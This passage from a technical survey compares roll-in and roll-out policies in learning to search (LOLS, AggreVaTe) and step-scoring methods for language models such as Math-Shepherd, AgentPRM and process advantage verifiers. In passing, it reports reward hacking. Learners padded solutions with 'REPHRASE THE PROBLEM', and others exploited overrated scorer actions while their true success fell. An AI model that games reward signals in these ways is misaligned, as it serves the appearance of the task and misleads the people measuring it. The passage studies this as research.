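To score a tag for "saw", the program first needs a tag for "John". The roll-in policy chooses the tags up to the word in question. The program then tries a tag for that word, and the roll-out policy chooses the rest. (The roll-out policy is the continuation policy under another name.)

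During training, the reference policy can look up the correct tags, much like the teachers that see a solution. It tags "Mary" correctly whatever the earlier tags were, so calling "saw" a noun gives a loss of 1 and calling it a verb gives 0. Suppose the learner finishes instead, and it tends to predict a verb after two nouns. Calling "saw" a noun now gives a loss of 2, because the learner then tags "Mary" as a verb, while calling "saw" a verb still gives 0.

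If the roll-out policy's later tags don't depend on the earlier ones, it adds the same number of mistakes to both trials, which cancel when the two are compared. Chang and colleagues point out that a bad fixed reference is therefore as good as an optimal one for this task and loss. The choice of continuation policy matters only when the action changes how well that policy does afterward.

### The LOLS algorithm

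Chang and colleagues' algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), takes one training sentence at a time. For each position in the sentence, the learner rolls in, and LOLS then tries every possible action. The reference finishes each trial with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the learner does. An action's cost is its final loss minus the lowest loss among the trials at that position. After each sentence, the learner updates its policy to prefer low-cost actions.

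Averaged over many trials, this amounts to scoring an action by

$$\beta\, Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\, Q^{\text{learner}}(s,a).$$

The contrast between two actions is then the same weighted average of the reference's contrast and the learner's. The patch-testing example contained three cases in which a single continuation policy gave a harmful score. With $\beta = 0.5$, testing gets a positive contrast in all three:

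| Case | Reference's contrast | Learner's contrast | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reference, capable learner | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Optimal reference, unskilled learner | +0.25 | −0.02 | +0.115 |
| Optimal reference, fault can surface later | −0.05 | +0.07 | +0.01 |

Any $\beta$ from 0.08 to 0.58 would work here, but other numbers could easily leave no value that suits every case.

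Chang and colleagues also judged the other combinations. If the reference rolls in, training can go badly wrong no matter which policy finishes. If the learner rolls in and the reference finishes, the learned policy can be far worse than one that differs from it in a single decision. If the learner does both, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which they call much harder. They recommend the combination used in LOLS, where the learner rolls in and a mixture finishes.

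### Where a single finisher misleads

Small counterexamples support these verdicts. In one, the program goes left or right and then makes a second choice. The optimal reference goes left, but it would also finish without loss from the right. If the reference both rolls in and finishes, left and right each have a loss of 0, so the learner may well go right. But the training data contains no second choices on the right, because the reference never rolls in there. The learner therefore has to guess and is wrong half the time.

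Learner roll-in solves this because once the learner goes right instead of left during training, LOLS tries both second choices from there and the learner learns which one works. This assumes the learner can learn the second choice. If it can't, an optimal reference will keep scoring left and right as equal.

(Letting the learner finish doesn't make reference roll-in safe either. In a variant of the example, the learner can't distinguish the two first moves, so it ends up on the right half the time. The reference still never rolls in there, so the learner still gets no examples of the second choice.)

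The other counterexample has a mediocre reference. The program chooses *a* or *b*, and then *c* or *d*. The states after *a* and *b* look identical to the learner, so it has to make the same second choice in both. The reference always continues with *c*, which gives a loss of 1 after *a* and $1+\varepsilon$ after *b*, for a tiny $\varepsilon$. So *a* looks slightly better when the reference finishes.

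Suppose that *d* gives a loss of $1-\varepsilon$ after *a* and 0 after *b*. The learner finds that *d* is the better second choice after *a*, and settles on *a* followed by *d*. Changing only its first choice to *b* would now cut its loss from almost 1 to 0. Roll-outs by the reference don't reveal this, because the reference would follow *b* with *c*. If the learner finishes even a small share of the trials, *b* has the lower average loss (with these numbers, for any $\beta$ below $1-\varepsilon$).

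### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem about LOLS bounds a weighted sum of two quantities. The first, with weight $\beta$, is how much more loss the learned policy has than the reference. The second, with weight $1-\beta$, is how much the policy could gain by changing its decisions at one step and then continuing as before, summed over all steps.

The theorem limits only the sum, so the second quantity can be large if the first is well below zero. In that case, the learner is already much better than the reference. Otherwise, the learner does about as well as the reference and is close to a local optimum, where changing any one of its decisions wouldn't help.

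Even with unlimited data, the limit in the theorem doesn't always shrink to zero, because the best action can depend on who finishes. In the last row of the table above, skipping the test is best if the optimal agent finishes, with a value of 1.00, and testing is best if the learner finishes, with a value of 0.80. These two values average 0.90. But the learner has to pick one action, and under an even mixture testing is worth 0.875 and skipping 0.865.

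A locally optimal policy can also be poor, as with the unskilled learner that stops testing its patches. Even reaching a local optimum can take a very long time. Chang and colleagues constructed a problem with $T$ decisions in which an algorithm that always makes the best single change needs a number of updates proportional to $2^T$, even if it knows every policy's exact loss.

### Good, poor and bad references

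Chang and colleagues tested the combinations on three tasks, with $\beta = 0.5$ for the mixture. The most informative is dependency parsing, which means working out which word each word in a sentence depends on. The optimal reference always moves toward the best parse still reachable. The suboptimal one does so only when the right move is obvious and otherwise moves arbitrarily, and the bad one always moves arbitrarily. With the learner rolling in, the percentages of words attached correctly were:

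| Reference | Reference finishes | Mixture finishes | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The reference should play no part in the last column, so its spread of 0.7 points gives a rough idea of the noise. By that standard, the mixture ties with an optimal reference and clearly beats the other two references. Even mixing in a policy that moves arbitrarily beat letting the learner finish alone by 1.9 points, which the theorem doesn't explain.

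Finishing with the mixture can give worse results than finishing with the reference. In tagging, accuracy was 95.6% when the optimal reference finished and 94.1% when the mixture or the learner did. Chang and colleagues write that LOLS beat SEARN, an older algorithm, on all three tasks, but they report 94.9% for SEARN in tagging. The third task was to classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. When the learner rolled in, the average cost was about 0.27 whichever policy finished. When a bad reference rolled in, it was 1.67 if the reference also finished and 0.32 if the learner did.

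They conclude that reference roll-in is always bad, which is a little too strong. In parsing, when the reference was optimal and the learner finished, reference roll-in scored 88.2%, compared with 86.9% for learner roll-in. In *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation*, Welleck, Brantley and colleagues (2019) also got their best early results by rolling in with a reference that used the correct text. They suggest that early in training, the noise from the learner's mistakes outweighs the benefit of its realistic states, especially if the model can fit the training data almost perfectly.

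### AggreVaTe and the expert's cost to finish

With $\beta = 1$, LOLS is almost the same as AggreVaTe, an algorithm from *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014). In AggreVaTe, the learner acts until a random moment and tries one action, and then an expert finishes. The cost from that action onward becomes the action's label. The learner trains on all the labels collected so far, and the process repeats.

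AggreVaTe extends DAgger, which asks the expert what it would do in each state the learner reaches and trains the learner to copy the answers. DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally serious. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the learner has driven straight off the edge, it can easily match the expert, who would also keep going straight, so DAgger may settle on that policy. AggreVaTe instead uses the expert's cost to finish, which is very high after the car goes over the edge. But AggreVaTe gets only one label per run, while DAgger gets one per step.

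AggreVaTe can produce a policy that beats the expert, but only to a limited extent. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the algorithm as roughly one step of policy improvement from the expert. In each state, the learner tries to choose the action that would be best if the expert took over from the next step.

That assumption fails when the learner can't do what the expert would do next. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short, narrow road to the goal runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The expert can drive the narrow road, but no policy available to the learner can. The narrow road still scores better when each choice is judged by how well the expert would finish from there, so the learner takes it and eventually falls, much as a Q-learning agent does beside the cliff. Learner roll-in doesn't help, because experience on the narrow road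 never makes the learner able to drive it.

For illustration, suppose the narrow road gives the expert a loss of 10 and the learner a loss of 100, while the safe road gives either of them a loss of 15. Under an even mixture of the two, the narrow road has an expected loss of 55, so the learner picks the safe road.

Ross and Bagnell's alternative swaps the roles, so the expert acts until it reaches a state and the learner finishes the run from there. The learner then does as well as any policy available to it that visits roughly the same states as the expert. But if the expert always takes the narrow road, the learner gets no practice on the safe one.

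### When the learner already succeeds sometimes

Chang and colleagues had good reason to call learner-only training harder. Early in training, a learner fails nearly every trial whatever action it tries, so its trials can't rank the actions. When a good reference policy finishes the trials instead, the outcomes show which action caused a failure.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difficulty grows with task length. If a task has $n$ parts and the learner gets each one right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^n$, and the signal-to-noise ratio of its updates shrinks like $p^{n/2}$. With 20 parts, a learner that gets each part right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of runs. At 50% per part, it succeeds about once in a million runs.

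Pretraining often puts a language model nearer to the first situation. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a group of eight runs has a 57% chance of containing a success, and the learner's own roll-outs can start to rank its actions. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance falls to 0.8%, and its roll-outs can rarely rank them.

In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) tested these arrangements on language models. Their reference policy, called the guide, was a model already fine-tuned on examples, and the learner started from the same model. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a judge model compared the learner's summaries with ones that people had preferred. The learner won 44.3% of these comparisons before this training, 49.0% after training with the guide finishing, and 54.3% after training in which the learner finished.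 It won 55.0% when the guide sometimes wrote the opening during training and the learner finished. These are single runs, but they suggest that a guide no better than the learner's starting point is a poor choice for finishing. On two smaller tasks, the arrangements scored about the same.

Chang, Brantley and colleagues also changed how LOLS combines the two finishers. Averaging the guide and the learner throughout training leaves the gap described above whenever the two favor different actions. The researchers instead let the guide finish for the first part of training and the learner for the rest. In theory, the resulting policy is locally optimal and at least as good as the guide, without assuming that the gap is small.

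Some recent methods similarly phase out other kinds of teacher help. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) reduces the weight on imitating the teacher as the learner catches up, then continues with GRPO alone. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports that fixed teacher answers help early in training but hold the learner back later, and that dropping them once the learner does better gives much stronger results.

### Switching partway through language-model runs

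On problems the learner almost never solves, a teacher can help in the middle of a run. In Yang, Zheng and colleagues' *PIVOT* (2026), the learner starts, a teacher writes the next few thousand tokens, and the learner finishes. Two of every eight runs get this help. The learner trains on the final rewards and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities in the part the teacher wrote. On hard logic games, average accuracy was 35.6%, against 19.5% for the best competing method.

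Learner roll-in mattered here too. On Minesweeper, accuracy was 14.8% when the teacher wrote the opening and 19.3% when it stepped in after the learner had written 512 tokens. When Yang, Zheng and colleagues replaced those 512 tokens with the teacher's own, results were substantially worse. Waiting for 2,048 learner tokens lowered accuracy to 12.5%, and more runs hit the length limit before the learner could finish.

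A teacher's step is useful only if the learner can build on it. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, measured this for 30,000 steps in mathematics problems. For each step, they had the learner finish 128 times from its own step and 128 times from a teacher's replacement. On failed runs, the teacher's step raised the learner's chance of success by 6.4 points on average, compared with letting the learner choose again. On successful runs, it added only 0.7 points.

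The learner's own steps scored −2.1 points on failed runs and +3.2 on successful ones, but this mostly reflects how He and Li sorted the runs. A policy's advantages under its own continuation average zero in every state, so selecting the successful runs is bound to leave steps that score above zero. The teacher's figures are more informative and suggest that the teacher helps mainly where the learner is struggling, though even on failed runs, 26% of the teacher's steps made success less likely.

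For coding agents, several methods let the teacher finish instead. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) switch from the learner to the teacher at a random turn, keep only the runs that pass the tests, and train on the teacher's part. On SWE-bench Verified, this beat training on complete teacher runs by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The learner's steps before the switch get no score, so the teacher demonstrates a recovery but doesn't measure what those steps were worth.

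*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a single switch with a mixture that chooses between teacher and learner at every turn. With a 4-billion-parameter learner, the turn-by-turn mixture resolved 27.3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the single switch 24.5%, and training on the teacher's own runs 22.9%. Li and colleagues call the single switch "AggreVaTe-style", but it shares with AggreVaTe only the order in which the policies act. The learner is trained to copy the teacher's action at every turn, with all turns weighted equally, and the cost to finish is not used. The comparison therefore shows which states are good to train on, but not which policy should finish the run when the aim is to score a step.

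Both coding methods rely on the teacher being able to continue from whatever the learner has produced. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) tested that ability by having teachers continue the same partial answers from a learner. Reinforcement learning on whole problems raised a teacher's accuracy by 3.8 points when it worked alone, but brought no matching gain when it took over from the learner. A teacher trained on the learner's partial answers was better at finishing them but solved fewer problems from scratch.

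## Math-Shepherd: steps scored by a fixed model's success rate

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels the steps of mathematics solutions without human graders. A model finishes the same partial solution many times, and its success rate estimates the value of the work so far when that model takes over.

### Eight attempts from each step

They call the model that finishes the solutions the completer. From the end of a given step, the completer writes the rest of the solution $N$ times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. If $K$ of the answers are right, the step can get either of two labels:

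$$\text{soft label} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0. \end{cases}$$

The soft label estimates the step's Q-value with the completer as the continuation policy. For the hard label, a single success is enough.

Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They used LLemma-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, as the completer, with $N = 8$. They then trained a process reward model, which predicts the label of the latest step in a partial solution. The completer never changes, so it is a reference policy, even when the scores are used to train a different model.

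Math-Shepherd used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewards from a model that scored only whole solutions raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring the steps added about two points. When the process reward model also helped choose among many finished solutions, accuracy reached 89.1% and 43.5%.

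These results are now out of date. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a newer model of the same size got 96.7% and 87.1% on the two benchmarks by a majority vote over eight answers. Using a scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data to choose among those answers gave a lower average over seven benchmarks than the vote did, 64.3% against 66.2%. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes later methods, including scorers that write a critique before they give a score, and labels from judge models or formal proof checkers. Researchers still label steps by repeated completion, but often add a second check.

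### What the label mixes together

Suppose one step contains a mistake, but a strong completer notices it and succeeds 7 times in 8. Another step is correct, but a weak completer continuing from it fails 7 times in 8.

| Step | Completer | Successes | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Strong | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Correct | Weak | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Correct | Weak, unlucky | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

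The wrong step gets a far higher soft label than the correct one. The hard label marks both steps as correct, although only the second is. It is also unreliable, because a completer with a true success rate of one in eight fails all eight attempts 34% of the time.

Chance affects the soft label too. If the completer's true success rate is $q$, the standard error of the rate measured from eight runs is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/8}$, which is 0.18 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.12 at $q = 0.875$. If two steps have true rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the standard error of their measured difference is about 0.25, which is 2.5 times the true difference. Reducing the standard error of a single rate to 0.05 would take 100 runs per step at $q = 0.5$.

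*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other unbiased estimate from the same runs has a smaller variance than the success rate. It reduces the variance by also using runs from the following step, which makes eight runs about as precise as ten. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead proposes training the scorer on the count, $K$ successes in $N$ attempts, so that it doesn't treat a rough rate as exact.

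More runs give a better estimate of the completer's success rate, but they don't show whether the step was right. With hard labels, more runs can also make a wrong step more likely to be labeled 1. If a completer recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the chance that the mistake gets a label of 1 is 34% with four runs, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64.

Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared completers on 160 steps that they had labeled by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, the hard labels matched theirs on 86% of the steps at $N = 4$, but accuracy declined with more runs. They attributed the decline to wrong steps from which the completer still reached the right answer. Larger completers and better training data improved the labels, and a completer whose training data left out the test questions did markedly worse. The best completer in *Math-Shepherd* was therefore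 one that had already been trained on the problems, which makes it similar to the teachers that were given the solution.

A larger completer doesn't always produce better labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels. The smallest, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the highest F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), at 0.70. A general model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.55. The two models differed in more than size, but the large model's score rose to 0.68 when a judge model discounted the successful runs in which the completer had explicitly corrected the step. Evidently, the large model scored lower in large part because it often corrected wrong steps and still reached the right answer.

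### Correct, or likely to succeed?

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training the same kind of scorer on each: a completer's rollouts from each step; a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each step and decided whether it was correct; and PRM800K, a set of human labels. They tested the scorers on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on solutions without them, averaged over four sets of problems. In a second test, each scorer chose the best of eight solutions.

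| Source of labels | Labeled solutions | Finding the first error | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows make the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions. The scorer trained on rollout labels got 74.0 on the easy GSM8K problems, against 60.9 for the one trained on the judge's labels, but only 19.4 against 39.4 on olympiad problems. It recognized only 41.3% of the faultless olympiad solutions, while the other recognized 97.1%. We would expect this if the completer often failed on hard problems even after good steps.

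The last three rows reverse order when the scorers choose answers, although the differences are small. Zhang and colleagues explain that rollouts train a scorer to predict whether a final answer will be right, but a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning. On such solutions in ProcessBench, a scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of cases, and one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

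Their remedy is to keep a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. This discards about 60% of the data, and the resulting scorer did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on a larger filtered set reached 73.5.

Whether a step is correct does not depend on who acts next, but a model's chance of succeeding from that step is a Q-value, which changes with the model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the name "process reward model" for estimates of either one.

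The confusion explains an apparent contradiction. Sun and colleagues prove that rollout labels are unbiased, while Xie and colleagues describe the labels' dependence on the completer as noise, and *SCAN* (2025) attributes wrong labels mainly to the completer's limitations. Both can be true, because a label can be an unbiased estimate of the completer's success rate and still be a poor indicator of whether the step is correct.

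The policy gradient formula requires the learner's own Q-value, which is neither a step's correctness nor a fixed model's success rate after the step. Correctness is the better target if people will rely on the reasoning itself, for example in a proof. But the success rate is better for detecting steps that are correct but useless, such as a true equation that doesn't help solve the problem.

### What happens to checks and corrections

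A step that checks earlier work may add no new claim to the solution, so whether it is "correct" is a poor measure of whether it was worth making. The fixed model's success rate after the check is more informative, but only when compared with its rate without the check.

Suppose the completer succeeds 20% of the time after a mistake and 50% of the time after a check that exposes the mistake. In a faultless solution, it succeeds 90% of the time with or without a check. The soft label then averages 0.5 for the check that exposed the mistake and 0.9 for the pointless check, even though only the first check improved the success rate, by 30 points. For this reason, Setlur and colleagues reward changes in the success rate rather than the rate itself. Hard labels hide the gain almost completely. With eight runs, the mistake already has an 83% chance of being labeled 1, and the check that exposes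 it has a 99.6% chance.

As in the patch-testing example, the gain from a check depends on how well the completer uses the result and how well it performs without the check.

Common ways of preparing the data also keep the scorer from learning that a correction can be good. Zhang and colleagues remove every step after the first one labeled wrong, because they consider correctness irrelevant from that point on, so the scorer is never trained on a correction that follows a labeled mistake. Other datasets mark all of those later steps as wrong, so the scorer learns that such corrections are bad.

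In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how scorers handle such corrections. They collected solutions with correct final answers, some error-free and some in which the model had made a mistake and then corrected it. The Math-Shepherd scorer accepted 79% of the error-free solutions and 27% of the corrected ones. For a scorer from Skywork, the figures were 93% and 59%. The filtered scorer from Zhang and colleagues had the smallest drop, from 98% to 88%. Because the test concerns whole solutions, part of the drop may come from deservedly low scores for the mistakes themselves.

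Yang, He and colleagues also had two completers label the steps of 1,000 solutions. The completers were built from different base models but fine-tuned on the same data, and they gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps. They agreed less on longer solutions. The choice of completer therefore matters most for long solutions, which leave more room for mistakes and repairs and involve the most checking.

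They propose that a judge model label the steps by two rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. On a test set of individual steps, a scorer trained on these labels had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the Math-Shepherd scorer, which rejected 62% of the correct steps. This is good evidence about corrections, but the rules help less with a check that finds nothing wrong, because the value of such a check depends on how likely a mistake was beforehand.

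### Ranking steps for an ideal finisher

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, try to remove the dependence on a particular completer. Their Process Q-value Model learns to rank steps by their Q-values under what they call an ideal optimal policy. They assume that after correct work, this policy is much more likely to take a correct next step than a wrong one, and that it reaches the right answer more easily from correct work than from faulty work.

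The ranking follows from a short argument. Suppose the work is correct so far and the policy's next step is wrong with probability $e$. Let $Q_t$ be its chance of success now, $Q_{t+1}$ its chance after a correct next step, and $W$ its chance after a wrong one. Then

$$Q_t = (1-e)\,Q_{t+1} + e\,W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_{t+1} - Q_t = e\,(Q_{t+1} - W).$$

Because $Q_{t+1}$ is greater than $W$, the Q-value rises with every correct step. With $e = 0.1$, $Q_{t+1} = 0.9$ and $W = 0.1$, it rises by 0.08. By a similar argument, it falls with every further wrong step. Under the assumptions, there is also a wide gap between the Q-values of correct steps and those of wrong ones.

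This "optimal" policy is still fallible. A policy that never failed could correct any mistake, given enough room, so all its Q-values would be 1 and they couldn't be used to rank steps. Li and Li instead assume a policy that usually stays correct after a correct step and seldom recovers from a wrong one. To approximate it, they used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to generate 32 completions from each step of 256 solutions. Its success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, so the assumption fits that model reasonably well. It would be less accurate for a model that often corrects its own mistakes.

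The equation also gives every correct next step the same value. So a redundant check of correct work should score higher than the step before it, just as real progress would.

In practice, the method still depends on the completer, because Li and Li trained on the Math-Shepherd data, in which LLemma-7B's successes and failures determined which steps count as correct. The ideal policy determines the order of the steps, but Li and Li's most effective training objective ignores the order among the wrong steps, since the data marks everything after the first error as wrong.

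The ranking did help to choose answers. Both scorers were tested on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, using solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With 128 solutions to each problem, the new scorer chose a correct one 51.4% of the time, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary scorer. With only eight solutions, the new scorer was right 47.6% of the time and the ordinary one 43.6%. Much of the increase in the gap arose because the ordinary scorer chose worse as the number of candidates grew.

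### New labels for each new learner

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) introduces AgentPRM, which uses the learner as its own completer. It trains agents in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A program can't continue such a task from text alone, because it would first have to restore the state of the game. AgentPRM avoids restoring the state by running the learner on the same task several times, then averaging the final results of the runs that share the same history and next action.

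In each round, the current learner collects runs, a scorer learns to predict their average results, and the learner trains to choose actions with high scores while staying close to its previous version. The next round starts with new runs from the updated learner, so the labels estimate the Q-values of a policy that is at most one round old.

The agent, a small model called Llama3.2-3B, began with a success rate of 64.9% on unfamiliar games. This rose to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. When the scorer also chose among 16 proposed actions at each turn, the final agent reached 91.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, got 76.1% without training on the game.

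The scorer is frozen within a round, and training against it for too long can lower the learner's success rate. In one of Choudhury's experiments, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the learner's scores kept rising, because the learner had found actions that the scorer overrated.

Frozen labels can also fail in another way, even if the scorer predicts them perfectly. In the patch-testing example, labels computed while the learner was poor at repairs would keep discouraging tests after it had become good at repairs. New labels correct this if the learner still tests sometimes. Otherwise, AgentPRM has no runs with tests from which to compute a label.

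Choudhury's results don't show how much the new labels contributed, because no run got the same amount of training with the old ones. Other experiments suggest that the first scorer could have supported further gains. With that scorer frozen, the learner reached 82% instead of 73.9% when half of its practice started from situations that an expert agent had visited, and 84% when it was prompted during training to explore different strategies. Both figures are close to the 85.8% reached with two rounds of labels. Using the first scorer to choose among the actions of the first-round learner, which it had not been trained on, also raised success from 73.9% to 84.3%.

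Frozen labels also take less compute. Yang, He and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps with eight completions each, and relabeling them for a new learner would take the same again. AgentPRM needs no extra completions, but if an action appears in only one run, its label depends on that run's success or failure alone.

To steady the training when runs are scarce, Choudhury combines the two kinds of label:

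$$(1-\alpha)\,Q^{\text{learner}}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\text{ref}}(s,a).$$

The second term is the action's advantage under a reference policy that succeeds 65% of the time. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives AggreVaTe. With 10,000 runs from the learner and $\alpha = 0$, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it climbed steadily to 82%, well above the reference policy's rate. But the reference policy's values came from 70,000 runs, so the steadier training may be due more to better estimates than to the change of policy.

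## Process advantage verifiers: progress under a separate prover

For mathematics problems, Setlur and colleagues had already proposed a sum much like Choudhury's mixed label. They score a step by its progress, which is how much the step changes the chance that a separate policy, the prover, will succeed. A process advantage verifier is a model trained to predict this progress, using success rates over repeated completions like those in *Math-Shepherd*.

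When a model writes a solution, a step $a$ in state $s$ leads to exactly one new state $s'$, the text so far plus the step. Under a prover $\mu$, the step's progress is therefore

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = V^{\mu}(s') - V^{\mu}(s),$$

which is its advantage under the prover.

### Why not reward the Q-value itself?

A Q-value gives a step credit for the state it started from. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. Suppose the search holds two partial solutions, from which the model succeeds 60% and 30% of the time. Three possible next steps from the first have Q-values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, and three from the second have 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. A search that keeps the two highest Q-values keeps 0.70 and 0.55. But the step with 0.55 lowered the chance of success by 5 points, while the best step from the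 second solution raised it by 20. (If the model had to finish at once, 0.55 would still be the better bet. The argument is that a search with limited room should also explore where it is gaining ground.)

A worse defect of Q-values as training rewards is that their sum grows with the number of steps, because they are never negative when the final reward is 0 or 1. If a strong prover can solve a problem from any point, every step gets a reward of 1, and a ten-step solution gets twice as much as a five-step one even if half its steps do nothing. Under the same prover, the progress of a useless step is 0.

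When Setlur and colleagues trained learners with a strong prover's Q-values as extra rewards, the learners began their solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", restated the question and often answered it incorrectly. Three of the four solutions printed in the paper are wrong, including one that finds 104,005 ways to choose a committee of 4 from a club of 25 (there are 12,650). In another run, Setlur and colleagues used the Q-values of the model from which training started as the extra rewards. They report that test accuracy soon dropped while the training reward kept rising.

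The sum is only part of the explanation, because it matters only when a step gets credit for the rewards of later steps, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the update that Setlur and colleagues derive, a step gets only its own extra reward. The Q-value and the advantage then differ by the baseline $V^{\mu}(s)$, so they produce the same update on average. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the practical difference to noise. With raw Q-values, as in the patch-testing example, the update raises the probability of every sampled step, so a useless step can become common before the learner has sampled anything better.

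Agents can also collect a step reward repeatedly. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that credits steps in a failed run for matching a successful run at the same task. A match earns credit only if it lies further along the successful run than every earlier match. Without this rule, an agent could earn the reward again by returning to a similar situation. Removing the rule lowered the overall success rate by 3.6 points to 90.1%.

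### What the prover adds to the update

The training signal for a step is

$$Q^{\text{learner}}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\text{prover}}(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

If the prover is the learner, the second term is $\alpha\,(Q^{\text{learner}} - V^{\text{learner}})$. The state value is a baseline and drops out of the average update, which leaves $(1+\alpha)\,Q^{\text{learner}}$. The expected update then points in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone and is $1+\alpha$ times as long. A higher learning rate would do the same, so the prover must differ from the learner to change the direction of the expected update.

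Even a separate prover has no effect on the direction if a step gets credit for all later progress as well as its own. Number the states of a run $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and let step $H$ be the last. The values in between cancel:

$$\sum_{j=h}^{H} \left[V^{\mu}(s_{j+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_j)\right] = R - V^{\mu}(s_h).$$

(After the last step, the prover has nothing left to do, so its value is simply the final reward $R$.) Take an invented run of three steps that ends in the right answer:

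| Step | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Progress | This and all later progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Each number in the last column is 1 minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That chance depends only on the state, so it is another baseline. In this case, a prover of any quality affects only the noise in the update.

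Setlur and colleagues' method avoids this because it credits each step only for its immediate progress. Step 2 gets −0.2 under the prover even though the run succeeded. If step 3 had gone wrong instead, step 1 would still have received its +0.3, whereas training on outcomes alone lowers the probability of every step in a failed run.

Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, relies on this cancellation. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential at each step to that step's reward. The changes cancel over a whole run, so the shaping doesn't change the optimal policy. Progress is a shaping reward of this kind, with the prover's value as the potential, and Setlur and colleagues cite the 1999 work as a model for adding such rewards.

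But the optimal policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if steps also get credit for the later changes. Crediting only immediate progress removes this guarantee but lets the prover change the direction of training. If $\alpha$ is very large, the method closely resembles AggreVaTe, with the prover as the expert. Setlur and colleagues keep the learner's own Q-value in the sum because they want the learner to perform much better than the prover.

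### How strong should the prover be?

A very weak prover fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so neither registers any progress. To get provers in between, Setlur and colleagues use best-of-$K$ policies. Such a policy writes $K$ complete solutions and submits one that is correct, if there is one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the best of $K$ succeeds with probability

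$$1 - (1-q)^K.$$

(This assumes that the policy can recognize a correct solution. In practice, a trained scorer makes the choice.)

Suppose a step raises the learner's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3. Its progress is 0.10 for $K = 1$, about 0.17 for $K = 4$ and under 0.001 for $K = 32$. The best value of $K$ depends on how hard the problem is for the learner:

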